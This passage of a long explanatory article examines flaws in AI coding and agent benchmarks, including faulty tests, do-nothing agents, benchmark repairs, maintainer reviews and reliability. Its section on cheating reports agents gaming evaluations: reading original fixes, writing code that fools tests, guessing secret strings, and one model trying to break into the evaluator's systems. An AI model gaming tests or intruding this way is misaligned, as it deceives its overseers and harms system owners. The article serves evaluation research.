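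Lenient tests explain even less of the high scores on SWE-bench Verified, where 75 of the 82 faulty problems had tests that demanded too much because they were too narrow or too wide. Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, according to LMMarketCap's *Claude Fable 5 review*, which is 475 of the 500 problems. It must therefore have solved at least 57 of the faulty problems, including at least 50 of the 75 with overly demanding tests. A model that passes two thirds of such tests is either very good at guessing how other programmers solved the problems or has seen their solutions.

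The data company Datacurve tried to measure how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept wrong repairs and reject correct ones. It drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and asked a language model to judge the repairs. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong repairs and rejected 24% of correct ones. If the tests rejected 24% of every model's correct repairs, a model that repaired every task correctly would score only 76%. Claude Fable 5 scored more than that, so either the small sample overstated the errors or the tests rejected correct repairs from some models less often than from others.

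### What had replaced them by December 2026

No single benchmark has taken over. AI companies now report results on several newer tests, which try to avoid leaked answers in different ways.

Datacurve explained in its presentation at the AI Engineer World's Fair that it commissioned the 113 tasks in its DeepSWE benchmark from scratch, so models have no published fix to remember or look up. OpenAI used DeepSWE in September to present GPT-6 Astra, which scored 74.1%, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*.

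The software company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects write 150 tasks for FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that this took 40 hours per task. Version 1.1 gave a zero to any run that looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on version 2.0 in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*.

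SWE-rebench instead keeps collecting recent tasks, which a model can't have seen in training if its training ended before they appeared. But it collects them automatically from public projects, so the tests can still fail to match the issues. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes writing tests and reorganising code, checks for leaks by comparing agents' successful work with the reference solution. In the test-writing tasks, the two typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. This rules out word-for-word copying, but agents could still have remembered the idea behind a solution.

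The evidence that the newer tests are sound comes mostly from the companies that made them. Datacurve found that DeepSWE's tests accepted 0.3% of wrong repairs and rejected 1.1% of correct ones, but it used the same method as for SWE-Bench Pro, with a language model as the judge and only 30 tasks. A fault usually affects every attempt at a task, so 900 attempts at 30 tasks reveal little about the other 83. Cognition reports, by its own count, 81% fewer wrongly accepted solutions on its benchmark than on SWE-Bench Pro. An outside company has rebuilt one newer benchmark, ProgramBench, which Meta released in May. Its tasks require agents to recreate a program that they can run but not read. *ProgramBench Vetted* describes the rebuilt version, which has 50 tasks and extra checks for fairness and cheating.

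Some companies also publish scores on private tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, but didn't disclose how it had made or checked the tasks. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them for faults. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a leaderboard should also publish an audit of it, including the requirements hidden in the tests, the checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

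In 2024, OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings for every problem, but Ganhotra points out that it hasn't said which tasks it judged broken in 2026. With a list of those tasks, anyone could remove them, score the same models again and see whether their ranking changed.

### Did the faulty tests still rank models correctly?

OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and the size of the gains supports this. The best scores rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 80.9% in late 2025. Contamination worth 6 to 14 points can't explain a rise of nearly 48, and the faulty problems mostly lowered scores. An engineer choosing between models that scored 70% and 35% very probably picked the better one by taking the higher score.

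By December 2025, the differences between the top models' scores were too small to mean much. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were four or five problems apart on a benchmark with at least 82 faulty problems. Even with perfect tests, a score near 80% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

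There is some evidence that SWE-Bench Pro ranked models in the wrong order. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced it with DeepSWE in an index that combines several coding tests. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. It had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. However, Artificial Analysis switched to different tasks instead of repairing the faulty benchmark, so GPT-5.5 may just be better at the kind of work in DeepSWE.

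Models went from solving 2% of SWE-bench's problems to solving most of a cleaned-up version in about two years, even though many of the tests were faulty. This gives the rival view some support, because bad tests evidently did not stop developers from building much better coding agents.

Similar faults may matter more in training, where developers also use tasks made from issues and tests. A test that rejects every repair only wastes computing power, but one that accepts incomplete repairs rewards the model for leaving work unfinished. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro found more of these lenient tests than the AI agents did (9.4% against 4.1%), which suggests that automatic checks are most likely to miss the fault that would most harm training.

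## Agent benchmarks that can be passed without the skill

Lenient tests let coding agents pass with incomplete fixes. On some other agent benchmarks, an agent could pass tasks without doing any work.

A multiple-choice test is hard to pass without the skill it measures. With four options per question, guessing earns about 25%, and the model can do nothing except pick an option. An agent works in an environment of files, websites or databases, often with internet access. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that agents that can run code have many more unintended ways to solve a task. The result is also harder to grade, because it may be free text, a program or a changed database, and graders usually check only part of it.

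### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies had used to present their models. They drew on their findings, earlier reports of faults and their own experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its items cover task validity (can the agent reach the answers?), outcome validity (could a guess pass?) and reporting (do the makers give margins of error?).

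They then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. They also ran experiments to measure how large some of the errors were.

| Benchmark | The agent's job | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Doing nothing passes some tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
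| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no task done |
| KernelBench | Writing programs for graphics processors | Test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Loose text matching and an unreliable AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Using a web browser | Websites changed after the grader was written | 28 points too low |

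KernelBench runs the agent's program and a correct one on the same random inputs and compares the results. The inputs varied in their numbers but not in their size or memory layout, so a program that fails under other conditions could pass. Some functions also hardly respond to the inputs. For example, one returns $x - 2$ or zero, whichever is larger. If $x$ is always between 0 and 1, the correct answer is always zero, so a program that ignores $x$ and returns zero would pass. The 31-point figure comes from retesting programs that one earlier AI system wrote, so it may differ for other agents.

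In one WebArena task, a user asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and the AI judge accepted this.

Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks for their popularity and range, not at random, so their result of seven in ten is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general. The findings are about the versions available in 2025.

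### Doing nothing at an airline

In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and can change a database of bookings. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. In some tasks, it also checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

An agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o that attempted the tasks scored 35%. The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 tasks because the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome was an unchanged database. On the retail tasks, doing nothing earned only 6%. An agent that copied the whole database into its reply scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because it also passed some tasks in which the grader only looked for a piece of text.

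τ-bench also measures reliability, by how often an agent passes the same task in several attempts out of several. An agent that does nothing looks perfectly reliable on this measure, because it passes the same 19 tasks every time.

Impossible requests belong in the test because a customer-service agent has to turn some customers down, but the grader scores silence the same as a refusal. An agent that fulfilled one in ten of the possible requests and otherwise stayed silent would score 44%, nine points more than the GPT-4o agent. Reporting scores for possible and impossible requests separately would expose such an agent, as would requiring it to tell the customer why it can't help.

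### The repair of CVE-Bench

Some of the people who wrote the checklist had also built CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack copies of web applications with known security flaws. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes what Zhu, Kellermann and Kang found when they applied the checklist to it.

For one type of attack, the grader searched the database's log for a command that makes the database pause. The log recorded the command when the agent sent it, whether or not the database carried it out. The new version requires the agent to extract particular data. This change affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points. For another type of attack, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader also accepted contact made directly by the agent. Fixing this affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 percentage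 points.

The checklist paper reports a 33-point reduction in overestimation, which seems to be the largest drop for any agent, not the average. The new test may also be more demanding, since extracting data is harder than making a database pause.

### Four controls

People who use a benchmark can find many such faults with four controls, most of which are cheap.

| Control | Expected result | Fault it catches |
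|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | 0% | Tasks that count as done before the agent starts |
| An agent that acts or answers at random | Close to 0%, or the known rate for guessing | Answers that are easy to guess, and graders that accept almost any change |
| A reference solution | 100% | Impossible tasks, broken environments and graders that reject correct work |
| Reading the logs of odd results | Weak agents fail hard tasks, and strong agents pass easy ones | Shortcuts behind odd successes, and broken tasks behind odd failures |

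Running a do-nothing agent, which should fail, and a reference solution, which should pass, tests the minimum condition that UI-Mate sets for its graders. A neural network that predicted a car's path without seeing the road was a similar control for driving benchmarks. Yet of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, nine did not report results for a trivial agent, and four had no program that could solve every task. A trivial agent can also list every possible answer instead of choosing one at random, which exposes graders that only search the reply for the right words.

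A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct answers. SWE-bench's narrow tests all accepted the original programmers' fixes but rejected valid alternatives. The first three controls also cannot reveal whether an agent looked up the answer, so CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards and testing within NIST, recommends reviewing the logs of agents' runs.

The CVE-Bench researchers made one repair because an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, unexpectedly kept passing a task that required it to build a malicious web server. They investigated and found that the agent had contacted the forbidden server directly.

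Failures caused by flawed tasks are easier to miss because the tasks simply look hard. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 639 tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a text command line. For 125 of them, no agent had passed without cheating. The pass rate alone can't show whether such a task is beyond current agents or has vague instructions, a broken reference solution or a faulty grader. A benchmark maker who looks for hard tasks by keeping everything that agents fail will therefore keep broken ones too.

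### How often agents cheat

Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that in April 2026 a Berkeley team showed how to score highly on eight leading agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. This reveals a weakness in the benchmarks' design, but it does not show that anyone obtained published scores that way, which depends on what the agent did in those runs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that, on the AutoLab benchmark, whether a task can be cheated varies independently of whether agents cheat on it. It identified 24 tasks with shortcuts, but several agents completed such tasks by doing the work.

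The AI company Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that agents could find solutions to tasks in all four of the agent benchmarks it used, either online or in the version history stored with the code. Poolside removed the leaked history, then checked its own runs and found no significant cheating.

CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating in late 2025 and confirmed each successful case by hand. Of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it found that OpenAI's o3 had passed two by reading newer versions of the code and o4-mini had passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without solving the problem. It found no such passes by three other models. CAISI says that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret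 string, all 14 models tried to guess the string at least once, and none succeeded.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in its hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum rates, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some attempts. But AISI also reviews logs by hand before it publishes a score. It writes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results.

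One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. A task that can't be passed honestly can encourage an agent to cheat.

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, reports much higher rates. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to examine 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if it was clear from the log that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut to influence its grade. The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro.

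| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

These figures count a task if even one of several passing runs contained a violation, and they include only tasks that all the models being compared had passed, so they don't measure the share of a published score that came from cheating. The rates were far lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 5% for the Claude models. The evidence that the AI judges are accurate is limited. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The judges matched them on all 31, but those were presumably the clearer cases.

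Differences in what agents could access may explain part of the variation. The most common violation was reading the original fix in the project's version history, which is possible only if the test environment includes that history. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the history or the internet, so they don't attribute the sharp fall in violations among the newest models to better alignment. They also cite a METR study in which OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because agents could see the scoring program in the first.

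The results help explain why Claude Fable 5 scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro than it could have by solving only the sound tasks. It now seems likely that the model looked up some of the original fixes. However, Luo and colleagues did not examine the runs behind the published score, and whoever ran them may have blocked access to those fixes.

The people who submit agents can cheat too. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes a company that hid encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another company uploaded each task's tests with its agent and said this was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both from the leaderboard. It now requires logs of all passing runs, has an AI judge check them, and gives a run no credit if the agent found the solution online.

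### What the makers have repaired

At least two benchmarks besides CVE-Bench have been corrected. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed 28 of 89 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. In some, outside software had changed since the task was written. Others gave agents too little time or computing power for a valid solution, or had instructions that didn't match the tests. After the repairs, agents had solved every task at least once. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed more tasks and adjusted the time, processing power and memory that agents get.

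τ-bench needed many corrections. A Princeton leaderboard's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and the leaderboard offers the other 26 as *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The faults include answer keys that break the airline's own policy and bookings for dates that have already passed. The company that makes τ-bench has since corrected wrong answers and ambiguous tasks and tightened the grading, partly in response to an audit by Amazon, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. The announcement doesn't mention agents that do nothing, so anyone who uses the new version should run that control first.

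Luo and colleagues at Scale AI repaired three tasks, two of them from SWE-Bench Pro, and found that blocking a known shortcut isn't always enough. In one task, they removed the protected material from the version history and confirmed that the old shortcut no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new runs. They therefore recommend running agents again after every repair and reading the logs of the runs that pass.

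In the third task, agents had to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot arm from its 3D shapes, and three models passed by finding a description online. After the researchers blocked internet access, each model tried three more times, and the only pass was a single run by Claude Fable 5.

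## From a passed test to useful work

An agent can pass a valid test without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use. A bug fix may work but leave code that the next programmer can't follow, or a report may reach the right answer but omit the figures its reader asked for. Researchers have measured this gap by asking people whether they would accept agents' work and by timing people who use AI in their own jobs.

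### Would the maintainers accept the code?

In March 2026 METR published a study of patches that AI models had written to fix problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted.

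METR asked the maintainers to judge each patch as they would in their normal work and didn't tell them who had written it. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember an old patch. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models. An AI patch that failed the benchmark's own tests counted as rejected.

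The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections must reflect personal taste or standards that have changed. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose an agent attempts 100 problems, 60 of its repairs pass the tests, and the maintainers accept 27 of those. Its adjusted acceptance rate is

$$\frac{27\%}{68\%} \approx 40\%$$

The test score stays at 60% because all the human patches pass the tests, so the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments is 20 points, not 33.

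This adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the true acceptance rate is lower. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the agent in the example from 50% down to 34%.

Across the five models, the gap averaged 24.2 points with the adjustment and 34.9 without it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so it depends a good deal on the project or the reviewer.

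METR also tried counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness about small details doesn't explain the gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

Some patches passed the tests but didn't solve the reported problem, or they broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

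The problems maintainers found differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. SWE-bench's tests don't reward code quality, so models can evidently improve in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models.

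METR found only weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores. The difference was 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 20. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

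METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for models of late 2026.

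### Developers with and without AI

A test of finished patches can't show whether AI saves people time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR that tested this. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects, which they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools.

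The tasks took 19% longer with AI. This surprised many experts, including METR's researchers, because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results of both trials.

| Trial | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
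|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from losing time to saving it is what one would expect from better tools. But both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

AI had become so popular with developers that the trial no longer gave reliable results. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Developers who ran several agents at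 once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Most of these problems leave out the tasks and people that gain most from AI, so the true saving was probably larger than the estimates, though how much larger is unknown. Some developers report very large savings, but METR's first trial showed that such reports can be unreliable.

### Tests built from paid and everyday work

Other researchers have tried to narrow the gap by making the test more like a job. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

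The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied 550 projects, of which 240 were complete and good enough to use. They include video, audio, 3D models and engineering drawings, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. The index excludes jobs that need physical work or contact with the client. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

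*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is based on about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests, and developers turned common kinds into 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Each task comes with realistic files, some of them outdated or contradictory. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the tasks against a list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Test code grades the other ten.

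In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks from their own research institute, including planning research projects and graphic design.

| Test | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Results that experts rate as good as or better than a professional's | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects that a reasonable client would accept | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
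| ShellBench | Attempts that meet every criterion | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Average score on a list of requirements | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

The GDPval figure is a year old, and newer models have very likely passed it. The Decoder reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% eight months before Claude Fable 5's result. AI had failed every task in a smaller trial at Epoch AI in February. The top three models on ShellBench scored within 1.1 points of one another, which is too close to rank them on 100 tasks.

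### Why the scores differ so much

Differences between the models can't explain the spread. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, although its predecessor GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in most of its GDPval comparisons.

Part of the explanation is how each test scores work that is nearly right. A hypothetical agent meets each requirement 94% of the time, independently of the others.

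| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 94% |
| Tasks with all 8 requirements met | 61% |
| Projects with all 30 requirements met | 16% |

The agent is equally good in all three rows. ShellBench tasks have between 5 and 13 criteria, with a median of 7.5, so an agent can score near 60% while making very few mistakes per task. A freelance project lasting several days can go wrong in many more places, and a client may reject it over one bad fault.

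Scores also depend on which requirements are graded. In one ShellBench task, the user asks for a dinner venue that suits a group of friends, and for the names of the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the right files. The user had asked for the files, so this requirement matched the request, but most people would still have been happy to book the table. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and spotting outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

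Omissions like this are common on ShellBench. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it.

Graders differ too. Experts who compare two reports may prefer the AI's without thinking either is ready to use, or prefer the human's when both are usable. ShellBench's AI grader seems somewhat strict. When people checked a sample of its verdicts on single criteria, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures. People chose the sample to cover different kinds of criteria, so these figures can't be used to correct the overall score. The grader's verdicts on six of 40 submissions also changed when it graded them repeatedly.

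None of the scores estimates how much of a job AI can do. ShellBench's makers considered difficulty when they selected tasks, so agents may well handle more than 62.5% of ordinary requests. The Remote Labor Index draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and its freelancers mainly produce files, whereas many jobs consist largely of talking to people.

### Succeeding every time

An average score also hides whether an agent can repeat its successes. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds $k$ times in a row is $p^k$. With a success rate of 90%, the probability of eight successes in a row is

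$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

This calculation is right for an agent that has the same chance of success on every task. A real agent's chance of success varies from task to task, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench show. Koc and colleagues ran each task three times under the same conditions.

| | Measured | If every task had a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
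| Three successes in three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra succeeded every time on about half the tasks and never on a quarter. On the remaining quarter, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Results were similar in a test of agents on Apple computers. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), the best system solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times.

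Users can work around consistent failures more easily than random ones. Suppose two agents each score 90% on processing invoices. The first fails only on one kind of invoice, and always fails on that kind, so an office can give those invoices to a person. The second fails at random, so someone has to check every invoice.

### Has reliability kept pace?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate these cases with a measure of consistency:

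$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$ over repeated runs. The agent that always fails on the same kind of invoice scores 1, and the one that fails at random scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the corrected airline tasks of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were.

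Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. An overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The score combines consistency, robustness to changes and the quality of models' confidence estimates. Newer models estimated their chances of success better and broke fewer rules, but they remained inconsistent, and rewording an instruction could still change the result. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at telling which of their answers were wrong.

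The consistency measure makes progress look slower than it is for someone who needs repeated success. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent and scores 1. If it improves until it succeeds half the time on each task, its consistency falls to 0, although it has become more useful. Agents can therefore get better at completing a task several times in a row while their consistency score stays flat. The study also used only two benchmarks with one harness each, and the overall score depends on the weights the researchers chose for its parts.

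There is some evidence of faster improvement on simpler work. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a test of whether models can answer 544 elementary questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. Google reports significant progress over six months. However, an agent that works for hours has many more chances to make a mistake than a model answering a single question.

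### When tests understate usefulness

Benchmark scores leave out much of what people do for an agent, such as choosing suitable tasks, explaining what they want and fixing mistakes. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a job takes a person $T$ minutes, instructing the agent and checking its work takes $c$ minutes, and the agent's work is acceptable with probability $p$. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, the expected time is

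$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

Using the agent saves time whenever $p$ is greater than $c/T$. For a one-hour job and an agent that succeeds half the time, ten minutes of instruction and checking brings the expected time down to 40 minutes, but 40 minutes of it raises the expected time to 70 minutes. The same agent can therefore speed up one person and slow down another. This may partly explain why AI slowed down METR's first group of developers, who knew their projects well and could do many jobs quickly themselves.

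An agent with a low score can still save time. At a success rate of 16.1%, a client who could check an 11.5-hour project in one hour would save about 50 minutes on average. The saving would be larger if parts of the failed attempts were usable.

People also help agents in ways that few benchmarks allow. They can supply missing facts, which helped a lot in tests where agents could question a simulated user. They can also write instructions for recurring chores. In the tests on Apple computers, an agent given instructions for common chores solved 89.4% of the tasks that matched them, while a plain agent that worked from screenshots solved 55.9% of the same tasks. On tasks without such instructions, the first agent had no advantage. A user who has the same chore every week can write the instructions once, so a test of unfamiliar chores would understate how useful the agent is to that user.

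Rabanser and colleagues point out that human review also let programmers adopt AI assistants widely while the assistants were still unreliable. They argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working on its own if its failures are unpredictable. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) recommend trials with real users because benchmarks can't show how an agent fits into an organisation's work.

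Review helps only if the person notices the fault. On ShellBench, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety criterion. In one task, the agent has to use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment without mentioning the entry in its reply. A user who checked only the appointment time could easily send a reply that mentioned the entry.

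## How misleading scores steer research and decisions

A developer choosing which version of a model to release, or a company choosing a coding agent to buy, may have little to go on except benchmark scores. It helps to split a score into three parts:

$$s = a + g + e$$

Here $a$ is the ability people want, $g$ is any gain specific to the test, and $e$ is noise that would change if someone reran the test. For example, a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers has a high $g$. Suppose a developer tests three versions of a model.

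| Version | Ability | Test-specific gain | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 0 | −2 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 1 | 0 | 71 |
| C | 68 | 5 | +1 | 74 |

The developer sees only the last column and releases version C, the weakest of the three. Repeating the test many times would average out the noise, but C would still come first, with 73 points to A's 72.

This is an unlucky case. On average the highest scorer is better than the other versions, though by less than its score suggests. Suppose ability and test-specific gain each vary between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If all three are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected share of the winner's lead that comes from ability is

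$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2} = \frac{4}{4+4+1} \approx 44\%$$

The best of 27 versions would score about 6 points above the average version, but only about 2.7 of those points would come from greater ability. If the versions differed more, with a standard deviation of 10 points in ability, ability would account for 95% of the best version's lead. Scores are therefore more useful for telling strong models from weak ones than for choosing among similar models.

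This kind of selection is one way that Goodhart's law takes effect. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) applies the popular version to coding benchmarks: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Picking the highest scorer makes its score a worse guide to its ability even if nobody tries to game the test. The problem grows when developers try to raise the score itself, for example by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark's tasks, because this can raise $g$ without raising $a$.

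### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model, like the one RoboArena uses for robots, turns the votes into scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

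To test how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where most of them work. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two such scores still benefits from luck.

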